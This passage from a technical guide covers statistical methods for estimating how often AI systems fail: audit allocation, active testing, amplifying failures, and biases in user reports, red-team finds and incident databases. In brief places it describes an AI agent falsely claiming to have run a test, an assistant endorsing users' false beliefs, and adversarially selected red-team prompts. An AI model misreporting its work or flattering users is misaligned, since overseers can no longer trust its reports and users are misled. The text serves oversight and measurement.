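| 9 to 1 | 142 | 276 | 51 |
| 20 to 1 | 267 | 284 | 49 |
| 50 to 1 | 510 | 316 | 39 |
| 225 to 1 (every flagged transcript read) | 1,004 | 473 | 18 |

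The team finds 142 failures instead of 510, but estimates the total more precisely. Reading every flagged transcript, the most natural rule for a review queue, does worse than a random sample because it leaves only 4,400 reviews for the audit. In Pinterest's simulation, too strong a preference for risky items also widened the interval.

The team doesn't know the failure rates in advance, but it can estimate them from a pilot audit or last month's results. A rough estimate is enough, because any ratio between 5 to 1 and 20 to 1 gives a standard error within 3% of the lowest possible.

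Neyman allocation optimises one estimate. A team that also needs failures for training may reasonably prefer 20 to 1, which nearly doubles the number of failures found with almost no loss of precision. Moving to 50 to 1 nearly doubles the number again, but raises the standard error by 11%.

### Active testing of language models

Active testing uses a surrogate, a model that takes little compute to run, to decide which test examples are most worth labelling. In the LURE experiments described earlier, Berrada and colleagues also found that a surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size.

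A team normally runs such a test once, so it can't see how much the result would vary. Berrada and colleagues therefore estimated this variation by bootstrapping. They drew many new samples from the weighted losses of a single run and measured how much the samples' averages differed. Their nominal 95% intervals contained the true error 88% of the time. The method can underestimate uncertainty when failures are rare, because it can only redraw what the sample contains. If an audit found no failures, every redrawn sample would contain none either, and the bootstrap estimate of the uncertainty added by the audit would be zero.

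The approach did not carry over to models that write out their answers. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, tried LURE with two measures of the surrogate's uncertainty on four benchmarks. With 100 labels, neither version beat random sampling on any of them. The researchers attribute this to the weights, because a question that the tested model gets wrong is unlikely to be selected when the surrogate is confident about it, and if it is selected, its large weight dominates the estimate.

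Their alternative avoids a separate weight for every question:

1. The surrogate answers each question ten times.
2. The method groups answers with the same meaning and measures how widely they are spread.
3. It sorts the questions into five strata by this spread, with one stratum for questions on which all ten answers agree.
4. It divides the labels among the strata by an approximate Neyman rule, and draws questions at random within each.

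Every question in a stratum then has the same weight. The table gives the number of labels needed to match the precision of random sampling.

| Benchmark | Surrogate | Tested model | Random sampling | Their method | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux (academic subjects) | Qwen-3.5 4B | Qwen-3.5 9B | 200 | 144 | 28.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (harder reasoning) | Qwen-3.5 2B | Qwen-3.5 4B | 340 | 266 | 21.8% |
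| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 | 30 | 22 | 26.7% |
| MMBench (questions about images) | Qwen-3-VL 2B | Qwen-3-VL 4B | 80 | 68 | 15.0% |

These savings average 22.9%. On MMLU-Redux, with a smaller surrogate, the method's mean squared error was 83.7% of random sampling's, close to the 82.8% that an ideal allocation across the same strata, based on the true spreads, would have reached. Rare failures leave more room for improvement. In the example month, Neyman allocation lowers the squared error to about 60% of random sampling's.

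A team should not copy the settings, however. Liu and colleagues sample each stratum at a rate proportional to √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the surrogate's average agreement with itself. The square root is at most 0.5, so no stratum can have more than 1.67 times the sampling rate of another. If the team put its own failure rates into this formula, it would sample flagged transcripts only 1.3 times as heavily as the others, and the standard error would be about 335 instead of 276.

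### Estimating rare failures by amplification

Some failures are too rare to find, however reviews are allocated. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) make the model itself more likely to fail, measure how often it does, and infer the original rate from that.

Their main example is Qwen3-8B, an open model that they fine-tuned to write secure code for comparing secret tokens. It fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, whose running time can leak information. ALE needs the model's next-token probabilities before the fine-tuning, p_M, and after it, p_N. It defines a family of models by

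log p_α = log p_M + α · (log p_M − log p_N) + a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the original. Positive values move the original model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning, so failures become common.

To choose α, the researchers sample outputs at several values without labelling them and measure how far each model has moved from the original. They use this distance to pick a value at which failures should be frequent but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises roughly linearly. In the example, they chose α = 4.5, and 124 of the 1,024 labelled outputs were failures.

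Extrapolating the line back to α = 0 and α = −1 requires its slope, which ALE estimates from the same 124 failures. For each failure, ALE uses the token probabilities to compute how quickly that output becomes more likely as α rises. The average over the failures estimates the slope of the log failure rate. Going from α = 4.5 to α = −1 covers a distance of 5.5 in α, so an error of 0.1 in the slope changes the estimated rate at α = −1 by a factor of e^0.55, or about 1.7.

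The same batch also allows an estimate by importance weighting, in which each failure has the weight

(its probability under the target model) / (its probability under the amplified model).

Reichherzer and colleagues compared the extrapolation and weighting estimates with direct counts for 41 combinations of model and task. Extrapolation was within a factor of three of the direct count for 37, at true rates down to a few in 100,000. Weighting also worked well on short expressions, where a failure takes only one form. A version that chose α with a labelled pilot had the smallest typical error, a factor of 1.19 against 1.36 for extrapolation, but it used about four times as many labels.

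For longer pieces of code, which can fail in several ways, weighted estimates were sometimes far from the directly counted rate. The table shows some of these estimates as multiples of that rate, so 1 would be perfect. Coverage is the share of the target model's known failures for which the same program also appeared in the amplified batch.

| Directly counted rate | Coverage | Extrapolation | Weighting |
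|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012% | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
| 0.010% | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.008% | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.39% | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.81% | 100% | 1.52 | 1.05 |

In the first row, the amplified model did not produce the failures that the target model makes, so no weights could recover them. In the second row, a single heavily weighted failure dominated the estimate, which can happen when an audit is too small. Weighting was the more accurate method when coverage was high, but a team can't check coverage without the direct counts it is trying to avoid.

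ALE estimates how often a model produces a predefined failure on a given prompt or set of prompts. This is narrower than an audit, which covers whatever users actually asked. The evidence for ALE is also limited to one model and short pieces of code. A developer with access to a model before and after fine-tuning can still use ALE to check efficiently whether the fine-tuning made a known failure rarer.

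### Weights in deep networks

Large weights can also lose their effect during training. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a neural network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 images of each. They varied the class weights from 256 to 1 in favour of cats to 256 to 1 in favour of dogs. The weights strongly affected the predictions early on, but the effect had almost vanished after 1,000 passes through the data. By then, networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, more than the 78% for networks with the same class weights but different random starting points.

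Weights matter for a model too simple to fit the truth, as described earlier, but a large network can classify every training example correctly. Training then keeps increasing the margin z by which the model gets each example right. The standard loss for classification, cross-entropy, shrinks roughly like e^(−z) once z is large. Multiplying it by a weight w gives

w · e^(−z) = e^(−(z − ln w)),

so the weight has the same effect as reducing the margin by ln w. For a weight of 50 that is about 3.9, which matters when margins are around 5 but not when they are around 500.

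In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) showed theoretically that when a straight boundary can separate the data, training ends at the boundary with the widest margin, whatever the weights are. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, argue that this happens because of the loss function, not the size of the network. If the loss shrinks like 1/z as the margin z grows, an example with a weight of 50 needs a margin 50 times as large to reach the same loss as one with a weight of 1, so the weights keep affecting the boundary. On image datasets, this kind of loss gave up to 9% better test accuracy than weighted cross-entropy. Based on their theory, they also favour weights equal to the cube of the class imbalance, which are much larger than the standard selection weights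 and no longer make an average unbiased.

A more recent reply, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026), looks at what weights do before their effect fades. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with ten each. Without weights, the network separated the common digits from each other by step 40, but the rare ones only at step 183. With weights, it had learned all four about equally well by step 70. In their mathematical model of the process, training reaches the same solution with or without weights.

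How much this applies to a monitor built on a language model depends on how long the monitor is trained. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to recognise paraphrases, and the most extreme weights took over 100 passes through the data to lose their effect. People normally fine-tune BERT for three or four passes, so the weights would still have mattered in ordinary use. L2 regularisation, which penalises large parameters, also preserved some of the effect, but dropout, another common kind of regularisation, did not.

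Large weights can also slow learning, which matters when training is short. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared giving rare data a larger weight with showing it to the model more often. The two are equivalent if every update uses the whole dataset, but real training uses small random batches. In a translation model with plentiful Czech and scarce Romanian, weighting made the size of the updates vary much more from batch to batch (a variance of 2.25 against 0.62) and slowed learning. Repeating the rare data was faster but led to overfitting sooner. In the sample selected by flag, a batch of 32 transcripts would contain one of the ten audit failures only about once in 48 batches, and that failure would then count 50 times as much as a flagged one.

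Li and colleagues oversampled rare languages for the first half of training and used natural proportions for the second. In translation, compared with using natural proportions throughout, this raised BLEU, a standard quality score, by 3.1 points for the scarcest languages and lowered it by 0.2 for the common ones. A team could similarly train a monitor on enriched data first and natural traffic later, but these experiments don't show that this works for failures at a rate of 0.2%.

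Other recent work on language models mostly uses weights for different purposes. The survey *Data Optimization for LLMs* (2026) calls reweighting one of the most prominent tools for improving training data, used chiefly to set the mix of sources or play down noisy examples. *Self-Privileged Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds, for weights on single tokens, that the target stays fixed if the weights do, but can keep shifting if the model keeps recomputing them from its own probabilities. Closer to the present problem, *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (2025) used importance weights to change the mix of mathematical tasks on which small models trained. The weights helped slightly when the test tasks differed greatly from the training tasks, and made almost no difference otherwise.

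None of these studies repeats Byrd and Lipton's test on a current language model, so a team can't assume that its weights still had an effect by the end of training. If versions of the monitor trained with and without weights give almost the same scores, the monitor's probabilities still reflect the enriched mix, and the team has to correct them afterwards. This problem doesn't affect weights used in evaluation, because evaluation involves no training.

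## Failures reported by users or found by red teams

Some failures enter a dataset without anyone drawing a sample, because users report them or red teams (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) find them. Each failure had some chance of entering the dataset, but nobody set that chance, so nobody could log it.

Suppose users report 5% of overt failures and 0.1% of subtle ones. The example month has 1,000 of each, so the team receives 50 reports of overt failures and one of a subtle failure. The correct weights would be 20 for an overt failure and 1,000 for the subtle one, but the team cannot work out either weight from the 51 reports.

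### Who reports a failure

Users report a failure only if they notice it, mind it and take the trouble to report it, and few take the trouble. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, studied a coding assistant that Google's developers use. The 372 developers in their sample exchanged about 36,000 turns with it over nine weeks and clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of them, or 0.6%. The researchers also used a language model to look for approval or annoyance in what the developers typed next, and found some in about 8% of turns, most of it negative.

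This second signal is more frequent, but it still depends on what users notice. Nam and colleagues point out that a developer may be satisfied with a plausible answer that is subtly wrong.

Users may like a harmful answer. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Anthropic's assistant Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some users acted on false beliefs that Claude had endorsed, and most of them still held those beliefs. Other users regretted sending messages that Claude had written. Complaints would therefore tend to come from the second group rather than the first.

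Sharma and colleagues also found that such conversations became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025. They could not tell how much of the increase came from a change in who was giving feedback. Dobi and colleagues report that measured prevalence at Pinterest correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

### Non-ignorable selection

In 1976, the statistician Donald Rubin set out when an analyst can ignore the process that caused data to go missing. His main condition is *missing at random*, introduced earlier:

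P(s = 1 | x, y) = P(s = 1 | x).

Selection is non-ignorable if it still depends on the label after accounting for everything recorded. User reports are a clear case, because users seldom report harmless outputs. Deliberate selection by label is also non-ignorable, but the team knows the selection probabilities and can correct for them by dividing each example's weight by its probability of selection.

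With user reports, the team observes only a product:

P(y = 1, s = 1 | x) = P(s = 1 | y = 1, x) · P(y = 1 | x).

The first factor on the right is the reporting rate and the second is the failure rate. A high value of one can offset a low value of the other, so months with very different failure rates can produce the same number of reports. Each month in this table has a million transcripts.

| Overt failures | Share reported | Subtle failures | Share reported | Reports | True failure rate |
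|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 overt, 1 subtle | 0.20% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 0.01% | 50 overt, 1 subtle | 1.10% |
| 500 | 10% | 10 | 10% | 50 overt, 1 subtle | 0.05% |

Collecting reports for longer doesn't help, because the three cases would go on producing the same numbers.

### Incident databases

Journalists and editors also help select which failures enter public incident databases. These databases hold only what someone has publicly reported or voluntarily submitted, as *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) adds that relying on media coverage makes them over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters had contributed more than 70% of the incidents in the AI Incident Database.

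A rising count can mean that people report more, that they use AI more or that each use has become more dangerous. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate these explanations in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. Their main case is conversations in which people in the United States seek support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encourages such acts or fails to discourage them. The last row is calculated from their figures.

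| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Matching entries in the OECD's incident monitor | 8 | 77 | × 9.6 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Estimated conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Estimated harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The number of entries rose six- to tenfold while the estimated harmful share nearly halved. Many of the OECD entries were duplicates or general stories. Removing these leaves three individual cases from the 77 entries for 2025 and one from the eight for 2024.

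The estimated shares are doubtful too. OpenAI had published how often its models responded badly in tests on difficult conversations about self-harm, and Mengesha and colleagues appear to have applied those rates to ordinary conversations.

### Red-team finds

OpenAI chose the test conversations much as a red team would. According to its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), they were "adversarially selected for high likelihood of eliciting undesired responses", and the error rates do not represent average traffic. The estimates of 2.4 and 4 million harmful conversations are therefore probably too high.

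Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more reliable than levels, because comparing two years cancels out a stable bias. OpenAI's figures allow a rough check of this, since the company reported how much an update to GPT-5 reduced undesired responses both in tests and in real traffic. The reductions in the tests are calculated from the published scores.

| Subject | Undesired in tests, before | Undesired in tests, after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
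|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | 80% |

The two reductions nearly agree for self-harm, but for the other two subjects the reduction is larger in the tests than in the traffic. OpenAI cautions that small differences in method can change its traffic estimates considerably, so the gaps may be partly due to measurement.

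Selection could also explain part of the gaps. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* describes the tests as built around cases that its existing models did not yet handle ideally. A collection of one model's failures will make that model look bad. In an extreme example, a model fails on each of 1,000 prompts with probability 10%, and a red team keeps the 100 on which it failed. If the team reruns those prompts, the same model will fail on about ten, an apparent 90% drop in failures. The team can avoid this error by collecting new responses from both the old and the new model, but the prompts will still over-represent the old model's weaknesses.

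Red teams also tend to stop when they succeed. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success, and the team stops at its first success, on attempt N. The obvious estimate of the success rate is 1/N, but this averages 26% because early successes produce very high estimates. If the team instead continues until its second success, on attempt N, then 1/(N − 1) averages the correct 10%. This estimate still covers only the kinds of attempts the team chose to make, and calculating it requires a log of the failed ones.

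A red team cannot calculate its coverage, the share of all existing kinds of failure that it has found, from its finds alone, because it does not know how many kinds it has missed. Mengesha and colleagues had a similar problem with deliberate misuse. They could not classify the trends in cyberattacks and deepfake scams because attackers do not announce their attempts and unsuccessful ones go unreported.

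### Heckman's selection model

The economist James Heckman proposed a remedy in 1979, which is to model the hidden selection along with the outcome. Suppose reviewers give a harm score from 0 to 10 to every conversation on which a user comments. Some unrecorded motive u makes users more likely to comment, and it may also be related to the harm. If u follows a normal distribution and harm rises with u in a straight line, then

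average harm where users commented = average harm overall + c · λ,

where λ is the average of u among the conversations with comments, and c measures how strongly the motive is related to harm. The value of λ follows from the share of conversations that get a comment. It is 2.06 standard deviations if the share is 5% and 1.40 if the share is 20%.

To estimate c, the team needs a variable that affects reporting but not failure. It could ask a random half of users for a comment after each conversation. Suppose this raises the share of conversations with comments from 5% to 20%, and the average harm score of those conversations falls from 3.06 to 2.40. λ also falls by 0.66, from 2.06 to 1.40, so c is 1, and the average harm across all conversations is 3.06 − 2.06 = 1.0.

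The request is a good choice of variable because the team randomised it, provided that users don't change how they use the assistant in response. Device type would be a worse choice because, although the comment button may be harder to find on a phone, phone users may also ask for different things.

The result still depends on the normal distribution and the straight line the team uses to extrapolate from the 20% of users who comment to the 80% who don't. A straight line is hard to defend when 99.8% of conversations are harmless. Without such assumptions, the team cannot calculate the number of failures from the experiment. For example, if requests for comments double the number of confirmed failures that users report, the reporting rate may have risen from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%.

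### Sensitivity analysis

A team can also calculate how strong hidden selection would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose reviewers opened 1,000 transcripts that caught their attention and found 50 failures, and the team wants to claim that more than 1% of all transcripts are failures. If reviewers were Γ times as likely to open a failure as a harmless transcript, the odds of failure among the opened transcripts are Γ times the odds among all transcripts, as with selection by label.

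The odds of failure are 50 to 950, or 0.053, among the opened transcripts and 0.010 in a population with a failure rate of 1%. The ratio of these odds is about 5.2, so the claim is safe only if Γ is below that. Γ could easily be higher if the reviewers were looking for trouble, and with a true rate of 0.2% it would be 26. The team cannot estimate Γ from the data, so it has to judge from what it knows about the reviewers whether a value of 5.2 is plausible.

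The same reasoning applies to trends. Suppose reports fall from 51 to 30 after a new model comes out. The number of failures has fallen too, unless the average reporting rate dropped by at least 41%. The rate can drop that much even if users are just as willing to report as before. If the new model makes 580 overt and 1,420 subtle failures, still 2,000 in total, the same users will file about 30 reports.

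Liu and colleagues point to a framework by Rambachan and colleagues for algorithms that predict outcomes such as bail violations. It bounds performance under different limits on hidden selection, and these bounds are narrower than the worst-case bounds described earlier.

### Capture–recapture

Capture–recapture, which gave too low a total in the earlier example with two detectors, comes from wildlife studies, in which researchers catch and mark some animals, release them and later catch a second batch. The share of the second batch that carries marks estimates the share of all animals that they caught the first time. For failures, the detector's confirmed finds can serve as the first batch and user reports as the second:

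estimated total = (failures found by the detector × failures reported by users) / failures on both lists.

In the example month, the detector found 1,000 failures and users reported 51. The detector flags 90% of overt failures and 10% of subtle ones, so it also flagged 45 of the 50 overt failures that users reported and, on average, 0.1 of the single subtle one. The estimated total is

51 × 1,000 / 45.1 ≈ 1,130,

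when the true total is 2,000. The detector's recall would appear to be 88% instead of 50%.

*Doubly Robust Machine Learning for Population Size Estimation with Missing Covariates* (2026) lists four assumptions behind the two-list method:

- The population stays the same between the two captures.
- Every member has the same chance of capture.
- The two captures are independent.
- Nobody makes mistakes in matching the lists.

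The example violates the second assumption. As with the two detectors, both lists favour overt failures, so they overlap too much. As *On the Estimation of Population Size from a Dependent Triple Record System* (2019) explains, unequal chances of being listed bias the estimate if they occur in both lists but not if they occur in only one. If users had reported 2.55% of each kind of failure, they would still have filed 51 reports, but only 25.5 would have been on both lists, and the estimate would have been 2,000.

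The error can also go the other way. If users reported 1% of overt failures and 5% of subtle ones, the estimate would be 60 × 1,000 / 14, or about 4,290. According to *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024), wrongly assuming equal chances may bias the total "in arbitrary ways".

The usual confidence interval does not show the error. With 45 of 51 reports on both lists, it runs from about 1,050 to 1,310, which excludes the true total.

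Estimating overt and subtle failures separately would solve the problem in principle. For overt failures, the estimate is 50 × 900 / 45 = 1,000, which is correct. But there is only one report of a subtle failure a month, and it matches one of the detector's finds only a tenth of the time. Most months would have no matches, so the team would have to divide by zero, and it would need about 100 months to collect ten matches.

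*Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) notes that some researchers therefore settle for a lower bound on the total. If the team is confident that failures more likely to be on one list are also more likely to be on the other, it can claim a total of at least about 1,130, ignoring sampling error. But the two lists already contain 1,006 different failures, so this bound adds little.

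The lists can also affect each other directly, which *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014) calls source correlation. If the detector blocks the outputs it flags, users never see them, so the lists don't overlap at all. Training the detector on user reports makes them overlap too much.

Replacing the user reports with a random sample avoids these problems, because every failure then has the same chance of being on the second list. A random 1% of the month's transcripts would contain about 20 failures, and the detector would have flagged about ten of them. The estimate is 20 × 1,000 / 10 = 2,000.

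### Weighting when something is unrecorded

Weighting may still be possible when selection is non-ignorable. The simulations by Corbin and colleagues, described earlier, also measured precision when selection depended on recorded features (at random) or on the label (not at random). The true precision was 75% in both cases.

| Selection | Cases favoured | Precision without weights | Precision with weights |
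|---|---|---|---|
| Completely at random | None | 75% | 75% |
| At random | Hard to predict | 63% | 75% |
| At random | Easy to predict | 85% | 75% |
| Not at random | Negative | 61% | 75% |
| Not at random | Positive | 86% | 75% |

When selection favoured negative cases, a model with perfectly accurate probabilities also appeared to overestimate risk, and weighting corrected this. The weights worked even when selection depended on the label, but only because the researchers had set the selection probabilities themselves. For their hospital models, Corbin and colleagues considered estimating how often doctors follow an alert, but decided against it because whether a doctor does so probably depends on unrecorded facts about the patient.

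Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, simulated what happens when the weights leave out such a factor. They studied predicting heart attacks and related conditions from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. In the simulation, only some disease showed on the ECG. Doctors ordered a definitive test if the ECG looked bad or if the patient had other worrying signs, which were not available to the model. The risks below are calculated from the simulation's settings.

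| ECG | Risk among all patients | Risk among tested patients | Risk among untested patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least abnormal | 35% | 75% | 14% |
| Most abnormal | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Doctors tested patients with a normal-looking ECG mainly when something else worried them, so most of those they tested were ill. A model trained on tested patients therefore learned to associate a normal-looking ECG with high risk, although it meant low risk for everyone else. Schubert and colleagues tried two sets of weights and used AUC to measure how well each model ranked untested patients by risk. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

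| Training on tested patients | AUC among untested patients |
|---|---|
| No weights | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG alone | 0.378 |
| Weights based on the ECG and the hidden signs | 0.638 |
| No weights, only disease visible on the ECG counted as positive | 0.638 |

Weights based on the ECG alone had no effect because they give all patients with the same ECG the same weight, which leaves the apparent risk for that ECG unchanged. Weights that also used the hidden signs corrected the ranking, even though the model still received only the ECG.

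Real patient data showed a similar reversal. Three models trained on patients who had undergone an invasive heart examination predicted which of them would need treatment to restore blood flow, with AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. Among patients who had not been examined, the models predicted major heart problems or death within 30 days with AUCs of only 0.381 to 0.478. The two sets of AUCs are not strictly comparable, because they measure different outcomes: nobody knows which unexamined patients needed treatment. But an AUC below 0.5 still means that the models tended to rank patients who had heart problems or died below those who did not. Schubert and colleagues tested the weights only in the simulation, where they knew the hidden signs.

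User reports could mislead a monitor in the same way. A customer who knows that an invoice is wrong may report a conversation that looks ordinary. A monitor trained only on reported conversations may then learn that ordinary-looking ones are risky. Weights based on the transcript would not help, because the customer's knowledge is not in the transcript.

The last row of the table suggests that a team could also train the monitor only on failures that a reader of the transcript could recognise. In the patient data, models trained on types of heart attack that usually show on an ECG kept AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709 among untested patients. The team would then need another way to find the failures it left out.

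### Following up a report

One confirmed report disproves a claim that a system never fails in a certain way. A red-team finding proves that the failure is possible, though it may never occur in ordinary use. Neither conclusion requires knowing the selection probability.

Reports can also reveal kinds of failure that automatic review overlooks. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, had models revise their answers with and without users' feedback. The revisions that used feedback fixed the problems significantly more often. But when only the revision with feedback fixed the problem, language-model judges often preferred the version that was still wrong. A team that dismisses a complaint because its model-based judge disagrees could therefore miss a real failure.

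Once a report reveals a new kind of failure, the team can search for more cases and sample them with known probabilities. Suppose the single subtle report in the example month concerns an agent that claimed to have run a test. The team writes a check for similar claims and runs it on all the unflagged transcripts. The check picks out 5,000 transcripts, including 500 of the 900 subtle failures that the detector missed. The team reviews a random 10% of those 5,000 transcripts and a random 1% of the other unflagged ones. As before, it also reviews half of the flagged transcripts.

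| | Without the new check | With the new check |
|---|---|---|
| Unflagged transcripts read | 9,890 | 10,340 |
| Unflagged failures found | 10 | 55 |
| Standard error of the estimated 2,000 failures | 316 | 235 |

The team reads 450 more transcripts, finds over five times as many unflagged failures and gets a more precise estimate. Reaching the same precision by enlarging the random audit would take about 8,100 more transcripts. A less accurate check would make the estimate less precise but not biased. The transcript that prompted the search, like the engineer's picks earlier, counts in the estimate only if the random draw also selects it.
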